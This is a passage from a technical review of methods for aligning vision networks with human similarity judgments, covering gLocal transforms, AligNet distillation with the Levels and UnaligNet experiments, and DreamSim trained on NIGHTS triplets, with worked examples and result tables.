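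Holding out images from triplet data means discarding many of the triplets. In their earlier study of THINGS choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues assigned two-thirds of the objects to fitting and one-third to testing, then discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups. The probability of keeping a random triplet is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one-third. Of 1.46 million choices, about 433,000 remained for fitting and 54,000 for testing. This split ensures that no object in a test triplet was used to fit the matrix.

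### Three ways to restrain the matrix

Testing on new objects detects memorization of the old ones, but it doesn't stop a matrix from erasing useful distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this in their 2023 paper by comparing three transforms. Each has a matrix W and a constant vector b, and defines the similarity of two images as

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ + b) · (Wxⱼ + b).

All three include L_global, the usual softmax penalty for failing to predict human choices, averaged over the triplets. They differ in what else they penalize.

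The **naive transform** minimizes

L_global + λ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty prevents the matrix from using large entries to fit accidents in the data. But it also pulls every entry towards zero, including those that preserve properties irrelevant to the triplets.

The **global transform** minimizes

L_global + λ‖W − mI‖²,

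where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, and m is the average of the diagonal entries of W. Multiplying by mI only makes all vectors longer or shorter. The penalty allows this because the size of the dot products determines how confident the softmax predictions are. Any other change to the space has a cost, so the matrix makes it only if it improves the predictions enough.

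Suppose a network has one feature for animacy and one for posture, and matching the human choices requires multiplying animacy by 3 but doesn't depend on posture. The naive transform multiplies posture by 0, so a sitting beagle and a running beagle end up at the same point. The global transform multiplies posture by 3 as well, because this makes W a multiple of the identity and reduces the penalty to zero, so the two beagles stay apart.

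The **gLocal transform** keeps the global transform's penalty and adds a term for each image's neighbours:

(1 − α)L_global + αL_local + λ‖W − mI‖².

To compute L_local, the researchers pass N ImageNet photographs through the network. If cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of photographs i and j before the transform, then

pᵢⱼ = exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cᵢₖ/τ)

is j's share of i's total similarity to the other photographs. The same formula applied after the transform gives qᵢⱼ, and the local loss is

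L_local = −[1/(N² − N)] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ.

It is lowest when the shares don't change. No human judgments enter into it.

Suppose a photograph of a beagle has a similarity of 0.9 to another beagle, 0.5 to a basset hound and 0.1 to a sofa. With τ = 0.1, the shares are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the beagle's contribution to the sum is 0.093. If the transform swaps the similarities of the other beagle and the basset hound, the contribution rises to 3.95. If it instead moves the sofa from 0.1 to −0.3, the contribution rises only to 0.094. The local term therefore prevents the matrix from reordering close neighbours but leaves it nearly free to rearrange distant images. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that odd-one-out accuracy hardly depended on the temperature τ.

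They chose α, λ and the other settings by how well the transform predicted human choices, not by its performance on other tasks. Later gains on other tasks therefore can't come from tuning the transform for those tasks.

### What the transforms do to CLIP

The table gives results for the version of CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on WIT, OpenAI's collection of captioned images. CLIP ViT-L/14 is an image/text model that represents each image with 768 numbers.

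| | Original | Naive | Global | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | – | 60.05% |
| Average five-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.92% | 69.91% |
| Average anomaly-detection score | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.49% | 95.19% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 73.7% | 76.3% |

The naive and gLocal transforms match human choices equally well, but they treat close neighbours very differently. Two of the pairs whose distances changed most are a cat and a traffic light, and an otter and a warthog. In CLIP's original space, their cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) are 0.29 and 0.31, so the cat and the traffic light are slightly closer together than the two wild animals. The naive transform changes these distances to 1.38 and 0.006, which makes the otter and the warthog almost indistinguishable. The gLocal transform changes them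 to 0.98 and 0.38, which corrects the order and keeps the two animals apart. CKA scores show the same pattern across ImageNet photographs. The ten largest principal components after gLocal resemble those after the naive transform, while the rest are closer to the original.

For the five-shot test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on five labelled examples per class in each of six data sets. The naive transform lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. A classifier can in principle make up for a shrunken feature by giving it a large weight, but with so few examples it needs a penalty on large weights, so features that the transform has shrunk almost to zero have little influence.

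gLocal helped most where classes were broad. On Entity-13, the classifier learns 13 very broad classes from some of their subclasses and has to recognize others. Its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On a set of textures, it rose only from 62.8% to 63.3%. This is what one would expect from better global structure.

In anomaly detection, the system has examples of only one class, such as cats, and must recognize when a new image belongs to another. It scores each image by its average distance from the five nearest known cats. The reported figure is the chance that a random non-cat gets a higher score than a random cat. The naive transform helped here too, probably because telling cats from trucks mostly requires broad distinctions, but it lowered the average from 94.79% to 93.09% for a CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B collection. The paper's statement that the naive transform impairs performance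 is therefore too broad, though it holds for five-shot classification.

The local term adds little. For this network, the global transform without it does as well on the five-shot test and slightly better on anomaly detection. Across all eight networks, gLocal had a higher five-shot average than the global transform in six and a higher anomaly score in five, usually by about a point or less. Most of the protection evidently comes from the pull towards the identity matrix.

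The transforms also improved the match with three data sets not used to fit them. With gLocal, the rank correlation with human similarities rose from 0.355 to 0.637 and from 0.363 to 0.732 on two sets in which people arranged images on a screen, and from 0.260 to 0.688 on Peterson's ratings. The gains therefore extend beyond the THINGS photographs and the odd-one-out task. The naive transform did equally well on all three, so even these tests did not reveal the 20-point drop it caused in five-shot classification accuracy.

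### Deliberately wrong judgments

The local term uses many extra photographs, so the gains might have come from the fitting procedure rather than the human judgments. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues made a set of wrong answers by randomly choosing, for each triplet, one of the two images that the person had not picked as the odd one out. If a person picked the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the new answer would be the cat or the dog.

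They then fitted gLocal to these answers. For all the CLIP models, the transformed vectors performed slightly worse than the original vectors on five-shot classification and anomaly detection, and much worse than vectors from the real gLocal transform. So the extra photographs and penalties alone do not produce the gains.

This does not show that the information must come from human similarity judgments, because the wrong answers also remove information about broad categories. A transform fitted to plain labels such as "animal" and "furniture" would be a more demanding comparison. Mehta and Bonner's results with WordNet labels suggest that such a transform might achieve part of the same gain.

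### Where the transform fails

gLocal did not consistently help the four networks trained only on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). All four improved on Entity-13, with ResNet-50 going from 49.3% to 59.2%. But all four got worse on the other broad-class task from CIFAR-100 and on the three data sets with finer classes. VGG-16, for example, fell from 34.5% to 28.1% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

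Muttenthaler and colleagues say these networks did not improve at anomaly detection, but this somewhat understates the decline. In the standard version of the task, scores fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. ResNet-18 dropped from 96.8% to 89.1% on a set of living things.

Image/text models did not always benefit either. The researchers combined gLocal with Tip-Adapter, a method for few-shot classification with CLIP. The version of CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on WIT improved on all six data sets, by almost 19 points on CIFAR-100. The same architecture trained on LAION-400M got worse on all six, by less than four points each.

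### Whether a transform only re-emphasizes

Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that gLocal can succeed only if a network already captures the concepts people use to organize things, and that ImageNet networks may not capture them. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017), which used Peterson's method to model how people sort images, similarly describes the method as extracting and amplifying relevant information in the network's vectors.

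A linear transform can only use information already in the network's vectors, since no matrix can separate two images that have the same vector. However, a matrix could build a human-like dimension from thousands of weakly relevant features, and then it would be odd to say that the network already represented the concept. The controls suggest that the network contributes a good deal. Reweighting shuffled or hand-designed features achieved very little, while CLIP's transformed vectors reached 60% accuracy on objects left out of the fitting.

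The explanation for the ImageNet failures is less certain. The earlier THINGS study supports it, since ImageNet networks remained far behind on sports-related objects even after fitting. But that study also recovered most of the variance in the leading human dimensions from most networks, and the gains on Entity-13 suggest that ImageNet networks contain useful broad distinctions.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. AlexNet and VGG-16 have 4,096 numbers per image, more than the 1,854 objects in THINGS, so a matrix can overfit much more easily than it does with CLIP's 768. But ResNet-18 also got worse, with only 512 numbers per image.

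ImageNet networks may also have had less to gain. Before any transform, ResNet-50 scored 96.5% on anomaly detection with CIFAR-100, compared with 91.4% for CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT). The versions of CLIP trained on LAION also started higher than the WIT version and gained less. Perhaps the WIT version's features are badly scaled for measuring similarity, as the example of the cat and the traffic light suggests. One could test this by scaling all its features to equal variance, without human judgments, and checking how much of the gain appears.

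The failure of a linear transform also does not prove that information is missing, because a network may encode it in a form that only a non-linear transform can extract. The earlier THINGS study did not try non-linear transforms. Attarian and colleagues cite work by Sanders and Nosofsky, who trained a small network to convert a classifier's vectors into positions on a map of human similarities. The small network worked well on new images, but its output could not capture more about human similarities than the map did.

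A high alignment score after fitting a transform can't be used to identify which network originally organized things most like people, because fitting brings networks' scores closer together. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted transforms to THINGS choices and measured how far they moved each network's similarity structure. Before fitting, the structures of different networks typically had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 with one another. The paper cautions in its subtitle that the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

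### Later uses

Richie and Bhatia (2020) applied the same idea to language. They reweighted the features of word vectors to predict how similar people find pairs of words, according to *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*.

In vision, a linear transform can be part of a larger model. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) fits one to networks already fine-tuned towards human similarity, because that fine-tuning may not carry over to a new task, and then makes similarity depend on a context image. A transformed network can also act as a teacher, providing similarity judgments as training targets for other networks. This training changes the other networks' internal weights, so they may learn features that a linear transform could not have added.

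## Fine-tuning on synthetic human-like judgments

Fine-tuning changes a network's own weights, which a linear transform leaves as they were. It can therefore reorganize the network more thoroughly, but it needs judgments about far more images than people have rated. The 4.70 million THINGS choices cover only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful vision models trained directly on so few images immediately overfit and lose many of their earlier skills.

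AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind, addresses the shortage by using a transformed network to produce the judgments. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method. Many of the control experiments are in the supplement to the 2024 preprint, which has the same title.

In one of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two networks directly on the THINGS choices. In almost every setting, the networks became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class. Even on THINGS, they scored lower than they did with AligNet. The small number of photographs may not be the only reason, because direct fine-tuning also used random triplets and single human choices, and AligNet uses neither.

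### How the teacher produces judgments

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, an image/text model that represents each image with 1,152 numbers. The researchers fit a matrix W and a constant vector b to the THINGS data, as in the global transform, but they train the teacher to match the probabilities of human choices instead of the choices themselves. THINGS usually has only one answer per triplet, so they estimate the probabilities with VICE, the method that recovers human dimensions. They draw 50 versions of its vectors from its bell curves, compute the softmax probabilities for each version, and average them. The loss is

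(1/n) Σₜ Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖W − mI‖².

Here p is VICE's probability that a given pair stays together, and q is the teacher's probability for the same pair. The inner sum runs over the three pairs in triplet t, and the outer sum runs over all n triplets. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The second term is again the pull towards the identity matrix.

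Muttenthaler and colleagues call this step uncertainty distillation. It raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Across a range of networks, it also matched new human choices at least as well as gLocal did, without gLocal's extra photographs.

The researchers then pass ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs through the teacher and group them into 500 clusters based on its representations. To make a triplet, they draw two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gives each of the three possible pairs a probability of being the most similar. Using more than ten million triplets did not further improve performance on other tasks.

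Students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot classification than those trained on triplets drawn using clusters, perhaps because three random images rarely include two that are closely related. Drawing two images from one ImageNet class and the third from another worked as well as using clusters, so the clusters are mainly useful for unlabeled image collections.

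Finally, the researchers fine-tune a student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If r is the student's probability for a pair, the loss is

(1/B) Σₜ Σ q log(q/r) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where B is the number of triplets in a batch, θ stands for all the student's weights, and θ₀ for their values before fine-tuning. To calculate r, the researchers divide the student's dot products by 100 before applying the softmax. A difference of 100 between two of the student's similarities therefore has the same effect as a difference of 1 between two of the teacher's.

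The second term penalizes drift from the old weights. It protects fine structure less directly than the identity penalty, because a small change to a deep network's weights can still greatly change its representations of some images.

### What a soft label adds

Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

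Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.80 to pairing the fox and cat, 0.15 to the fox and starfish, and 0.05 to the cat and starfish. These three probabilities form a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that the fox and cat belong together. The table compares three possible students. The hard penalty is the usual one for a single choice, and the soft penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

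| Student | Fox–cat | Fox–starfish | Cat–starfish | Hard penalty | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

With the hard label, A and B have the same loss, although B places the wrong animal closer to the starfish. C has the lowest loss, although it is much more confident than the teacher. With the soft label, A has the lowest loss and C the highest.

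Hard choices from many people would contain the same information as the soft label, because about 80 in 100 would pick the starfish. The soft label provides this information for a triplet that nobody has judged, but it is only useful if the probabilities are right. If the 0.15 for the fox and starfish reflects SigLIP's sensitivity to backgrounds instead of human hesitation, the student learns that sensitivity too.

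### Fine-tuning compared with a linear transform

The seven main students were all vision transformers. Three were ImageNet classifiers of different sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). The other four were CapPa, which had learned to write captions; DINOv1 and DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels; and a smaller version of SigLIP.

On THINGS, the students' accuracy rose from 34.8–51.2% to 59.4–62.5%, and three students slightly outscored the teacher. This test favours the students because the teacher had been fitted to THINGS choices. But correlations with human judgments also rose on two sets of screen arrangements and on Peterson's ratings of varied objects, none of which had been used to fit the teacher.

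Fine-tuning improves on a linear transform more for some student models than for others. For SigLIP, uncertainty distillation alone reached 61.5% on THINGS, and AligNet reached 62.5%. For ViT-B, the transform reached 45.5%, compared with 60.5% for AligNet. ViT-B's correlation with one set of screen arrangements was 0.06 originally, 0.23 after the transform and 0.75 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can therefore succeed with the ImageNet networks that a linear transform barely improves. This doesn't show whether those networks already contained the relevant information in a form that a linear transform could not extract, because the student may have learned it from the teacher, which was trained on many more images and captions.

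### The Levels data set

THINGS triplets mostly test broad distinctions, so the researchers collected another set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels. It has three kinds of triplet:

- coarse, with three images from three different categories,
- fine-grained, with three images from the same category, and
- class-boundary, with two images from one category and one from another.

The photographs come from ImageNet, which has many dog breeds. To stop dogs from dominating, the researchers grouped ImageNet's classes into 717 broader ones and sampled from these. They recruited 508 people online and kept the data from 473, after excluding those who failed attention checks, missed too many time limits or did not finish. Each participant judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. A network's choice counts as a match when it agrees with the majority.

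The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on AligNet. For the teacher, "after" means after the linear transform.

| | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% → 67.1% | 51.3% → 58.9% | 92.2% → 93.8% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
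| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Teacher | 50.2% → 68.0% | 57.3% → 58.9% | 90.4% → 93.1% |
| Human agreement | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The original ImageNet classifiers handled class boundaries very well, but ViT-B and ViT-L did little better than guessing on coarse triplets. This is expected, because the classifiers' training loss rewards separating classes but not arranging them.

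Accuracy improved most on coarse triplets. The five students of ViT-B's size scored between 36.1% and 57.4% before fine-tuning and between 65.7% and 68.6% after. The largest classifier, ViT-L, went from the lowest score of all to the highest.

Gains on fine-grained triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 did not improve. It had started well ahead of the others, and a linear transform lowered its score to 60.9%, so keeping its original accuracy was a reasonable result. The gains elsewhere surprised the researchers because the THINGS choices contain little information about fine distinctions. They suggest that the student models benefited from combining human information about broad categories with the teacher's local structure.

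Results on Levels also complicate the earlier finding that networks trained on EcoSet are less aligned than those trained on ImageNet. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests of four network designs, EcoSet training did better than ImageNet training in six of twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets, although they conclude that it did worse in most settings.

### Gemini on the same triplets

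The researchers also tested two of Google's multimodal models on Levels by prompting them to pick the image least similar to the other two in each triplet. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0% on coarse triplets, 58.8% on fine-grained ones and 89.2% on class boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, 61.3% and 89.9%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that neither model performs as well as AligNet. This is clearly true for coarse triplets and class boundaries, but on fine-grained triplets Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of the seven fine-tuned students. The two models answered in words after seeing the images one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how similarities are arranged in their internal representations. Both date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to newer models.

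### Why a network can beat human agreement

All the fine-tuned students scored above the human agreement figure of 61.9% on coarse triplets. The two figures have different targets, so this doesn't mean that the networks predict human similarity judgments better than people do. The researchers compared each participant's answer with the majority of the other four, but compared each network's answer with the majority of all five.

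Suppose four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat. Each of the four agrees with the majority of the others, but the fifth doesn't, so human agreement on this triplet is 80%. A network that picks the starfish scores 100%.

A network can therefore do better than a typical person by always making the most popular choice. Human agreement would be a fairer benchmark if the researchers also scored the network against each group of four. The THINGS results don't have this problem, because the network has to predict individual answers. The students remained below the noise ceiling of about 67%.

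### Uncertainty and response times

People usually take longer over choices they are less sure about. The median response took 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 seconds for fine-grained ones and 3.3 seconds for coarse ones. To compare networks with these times, the researchers measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities,

H = −Σ r log r.

This is about 1.10 when all three pairs are equally probable and zero when one is certain. In the fox example, it is 0.61 for student A and 0.11 for student C.

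Before fine-tuning, uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with response time on coarse triplets (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.18). The correlations after fine-tuning are given as 0.48 to 0.51 in the main text, but as close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and close to 0.5 for class boundaries in the supplement. The improvement is substantial by either account, and correlations also rose for fine-grained triplets.

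Response time measures uncertainty only loosely. Its correlation with disagreement among the five participants was only 0.33 for coarse triplets, though this probably understates the true relationship because five answers give a rough estimate of disagreement.

Soft labels are a likely cause of the improvement because they preserve uncertainty that hard labels discard. In a comparison of linear transforms, uncertainty distillation matched or outperformed gLocal at predicting response times and disagreement. But gLocal uses hard labels and also has a local term that uncertainty distillation lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

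### How the representations moved

In ViT-B's original space, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After fine-tuning, they were closer to other animals and further from unrelated things. Fine-tuning made the same kind of correction as reducing greenness in the toy lizard network, but it adjusted weights throughout a real network.

The researchers measured such movements with ImageNet's category tree. They first standardized the distances so that lengthening every vector would not look like a change in structure. In ViT-B, pairs of images from the same narrow class, such as two golden retrievers, moved closer by 1.73 units on average. Pairs from different classes of the same basic kind, such as a poodle and a golden retriever, moved closer by 1.51, and pairs that share only a broad category, such as an owl and a poodle, by 0.75. Pairs from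 different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, moved apart by 0.40.

The changes were generally larger in later layers. The students' similarity structures also became much more alike, although the students had originally trained on different tasks.

Lampinen and Greff note that nobody explicitly trained the students on this hierarchy, but the training data still contained it. The clusters determined which images appeared together in a triplet, and the soft labels specified how close those images should be.

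### Classification and robustness

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the new arrangement helps with tasks other than judging similarity. They kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its representations. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases across ten data sets, including ones of birds, flowers and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Larger ImageNet classifiers benefited more. With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

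The BREEDS benchmarks, which include the Entity-13 task from the gLocal experiments, test models under distribution shift. For example, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. Fine-tuning improved every type of model on all four benchmarks.

However, BREEDS and AligNet both take their photographs from ImageNet, so fine-tuning could place poodles near Dalmatians before the classifier saw either. Exposure to the photographs alone can't explain the whole gain, because ViT-B had already trained on ImageNet and still improved. But the AligNet labels also show which breeds belong together, so the test breeds are more familiar to the model than they are meant to be.

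Results from a network trained on AligNet alone, from random starting weights, support this concern. The network did as well as the pretrained students on the two broadest BREEDS benchmarks, but reached only about 27% on one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for SigLIP. Training on AligNet evidently works well for broad categories but can't replace ordinary pretraining.

ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that people can recognize but models tend to misclassify. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on it by up to 9.5 points, and the average gain, given in the supplement, was 5.6 points. After fine-tuning, the ImageNet classifier ViT-B still classified only 15.2% of the images correctly.

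Results were mixed for other difficult images. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and similar depictions, but SigLIP got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer model with higher scores before fine-tuning, gained little or nothing on these robustness tests and sometimes got worse, though it improved on most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests. Stronger networks may therefore gain less from fine-tuning than weaker ones.

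### The UnaligNet control

AligNet's student models learn from both human judgments and SigLIP, a powerful pretrained image model. A control called UnaligNet separates these two influences by repeating the procedure without fitting the teacher to human choices, so the clusters and labels come from SigLIP's original vectors.

On coarse Levels triplets, ViT-B rose from 36.1% to 56.2% with UnaligNet and to 67.7% with AligNet. Nearly two-thirds of its gain therefore required no human similarity judgments. SigLIP rose from 46.9% to 51.7% with UnaligNet and to 68.5% with AligNet, so most of its gain depended on those judgments. DINOv2 fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with UnaligNet but rose to 68.6% with AligNet.

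Most of ViT-B's improvement on fine-grained triplets evidently came from SigLIP. The UnaligNet control raised its score from 46.0% to 57.0%, and human judgments added only another three points.

In one-shot classification, AligNet differed much less from UnaligNet than from the original networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement comes largely from the teacher and the distillation method. The human judgments added a small but statistically significant gain. The 32 improvements out of 40 are therefore not evidence that human alignment alone makes networks better classifiers.

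For BREEDS, the researchers think human judgments played a larger part. Even the teacher, SigLIP, improved when they fine-tuned it on its own AligNet labels, and some students outperformed it on one benchmark. But this evidence is indirect, because SigLIP might also have improved after the same fine-tuning with UnaligNet labels.

The two versions also rearranged ViT-B's representations differently. UnaligNet moved images of the same narrow class further apart, apparently because it gave more weight to superficial differences, such as whether an image was in colour or black and white. To check this, the researchers selected 200 pairs of images, each from a single ImageNet class, on which the two versions disagreed most. AligNet placed the images in half of the pairs closer together than UnaligNet did. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the two images in each pair were in meaning,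 ignoring superficial visual features.

Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. Human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with UnaligNet's. These are strong results for similarity in meaning, but the extreme pairs and the instructions made a clear difference more likely. The difference would probably be smaller with ordinary pairs, or if participants were free to consider colour and style.

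### One teacher for every label

The ten million labels contain no new human judgments. Their human information comes entirely from a matrix with about 1.33 million entries and a constant vector, fitted to people's choices about 1,854 photographs. The rest of the information in the labels comes from SigLIP's original vectors. If the teacher wrongly groups two kinds of thing, generating more triplets will repeat the error more often.

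Errors are most likely for objects that THINGS covers poorly. On Peterson's sets of closely related images, AligNet brought most student models closer to human ratings for animals and automobiles but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. Specialized images, such as medical scans, would be even less like the objects that people judged.

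The students don't copy the teacher perfectly. All seven matched people better than the teacher did on fine-grained triplets, and three did on coarse ones. The penalty on changing the original weights probably helped them keep useful structure of their own, as DINOv1's unchanged fine-grained score suggests. Results on separately collected human judgments also show that the teacher's labels are often right, but an average score can hide a consistent error about a few kinds of object.

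Agreement among the students can't reveal such errors, since they all learned from the same labels. A better check would be to fit a second teacher, based on a different pretrained model, and ask people about the triplets on which the two teachers disagree. That would uncover errors specific to one model, but not those that both teachers learned from THINGS.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models ignore context and higher-order relations between things, though later work has made AligNet models respond to context. They add that representations may vary between people and cultures, whereas AligNet trains every student model on the same pooled labels. Human judgments also contain errors and contradictions, so the researchers doubt that matching them perfectly is always desirable in a technical system.

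## Training on perceptual judgments, attention maps and brain recordings

AligNet's labels derive from odd-one-out choices, most of which people make by what kind of thing each picture shows. Researchers can also train networks on other signals from human and animal vision. People can judge which of two beagle pictures looks more like a third, or mark the parts of a photograph that let them recognize a beagle. Researchers can also record activity in a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looks at the photograph. Training on any of these signals can make a network more human-like in one respect and less so in another.

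### DreamSim and the NIGHTS triplets

Earlier data sets of image similarity mostly covered two extremes. In BAPPS, people judged small patches of a photograph that had been blurred, recoloured or otherwise distorted, while in THINGS they judged different kinds of object. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) collected judgments about differences between these extremes, such as pose, viewpoint, colour, layout and the number of objects.

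The pictures come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, given the prompt "An image of a" followed by a category. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations, all from the same prompt. Participants chose the variation that looked more like the reference.

The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and collected votes in ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as its votes were no longer unanimous. They also discarded every answer from the roughly 20% of participants who failed a check in which one of the two options was the reference image itself. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, each with at least six votes and about seven on average.

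Fu and colleagues used this filter because they wanted quick, automatic judgments that everyone shares, not ones that depend on how a person thinks about the task. It removed about four-fifths of the triplets, so a network's score on NIGHTS covers only cases where people agree. A perfect network could therefore score close to 100%, whereas the noise ceiling on THINGS is about 67%. Guessing scores 50% because there are two options.

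To train a network on these choices, the researchers measure the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. If people chose variation A over variation B, the loss is

L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_B − d_A)),

where d_A and d_B are the distances from the reference. Suppose the reference is a sitting beagle, A is another sitting beagle and B is a running one. If d_A is 0.30 and d_B is 0.32, the network already makes the human choice, but the loss is still 0.03 because the gap is too small. If the two distances are the other way round, the loss is 0.07. Once B is at least 0.05 further away than A, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects the network.

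Fu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a network. One adds a small network on top of the unchanged original. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weight matrices and adds to them the products of much thinner matrices. The thin matrices amount to about 0.67% of the network's parameters, and training them worked better than adjusting all the weights. The table shows how often each version agreed with people on triplets left out of training.

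| | Original | Small network on top | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| All three combined | 90.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |

The combined model joins the three networks' vectors end to end, and its LoRA version is called DreamSim. LPIPS, a widely used similarity measure based on image patches, scored 70.7%.

The researchers then altered the images to see which properties DreamSim relies on. Its choices changed little when they flipped the reference image, and more when they removed colour, shading or structure. Replacing the foreground with noise had a larger effect than replacing the background. In a separate test of image search on sketches, cartoons and other renditions of objects, people preferred DreamSim's results 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%.

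Training on NIGHTS generally improved agreement with people on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making automatic judgments attend to visible differences more than to category. NIGHTS alone can't support that conclusion, because the three images in each triplet show the same category, so people could only choose by appearance. The drop on THINGS does show that training a model to match one kind of human similarity judgment can make it worse at matching another.

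### Which tasks gain from NIGHTS

DreamSim was designed to measure similarity, so it was unclear whether the same training would help a network with other tasks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned five vision transformers and one combined model on NIGHTS, then compared the tuned models with the originals. Each comparison in the table covers one model, one data set and one measure.

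| Task | Comparisons in which NIGHTS training helped |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the same item of clothing in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Dividing an image into labelled regions (segmentation) | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth from one image | 27 of 36 |
| Classifying ordinary photographs | 7 of 42 |

Some of the gains were large. In the clothing task, the combined model matched customers' photographs to a gallery of 21,438 images. Its first result was correct 13.5% of the time before training and 23.4% after. For counting, the researchers estimated the number of objects in an image from its nearest neighbours. They suspect these estimates improved because many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, so the networks implicitly learned to count from people's choices.

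Segmentation and depth estimation require information about each part of an image, but the human judgments are about whole images. For these tasks, Sundaram and colleagues averaged a network's vectors for the separate patches of an image, joined the average to the vector for the whole image, and applied the same loss. This allowed a judgment about the whole image to change how the network represents each patch. DINO improved on every segmentation measure, and DINOv2 improved on six of ten. DINOv2 got worse only on data sets used in its pretraining.

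The tuned networks also helped OpenFlamingo, a separate model that takes images and text, classify images. With each image, OpenFlamingo received three labelled examples, which a vision network had retrieved as the image's nearest neighbours. Its accuracy rose when the vision network was tuned on NIGHTS, even for medical images and frames from a game. The same change helped a newer model, IDEFICS2.

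Classification of ordinary photographs got worse in 35 of 42 comparisons, by up to 6.7 percentage points. For these tests, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's unchanged vectors. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS training hurts fine-grained tasks because images that look alike, such as a beagle and a basset hound sitting in the same position, may belong to different categories.

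The losses are unlikely to come from training on synthetic images, because one of the networks, SynCLR, had already learned from such images and its classification scores mostly fell too. The length of training also matters. Performance on the clothing task rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it remained better than before tuning.

### Comparing NIGHTS with other judgments

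More training of any kind might have produced the gains, so Sundaram and colleagues repeated the procedure with three other sets of 13,900 triplets each. BAPPS provided low-level distortions and THINGS provided odd-one-out choices. The third set used ImageNet classes instead of similarity judgments. Each triplet had two random images from one class, labelled as more similar to each other, and one image from another class.

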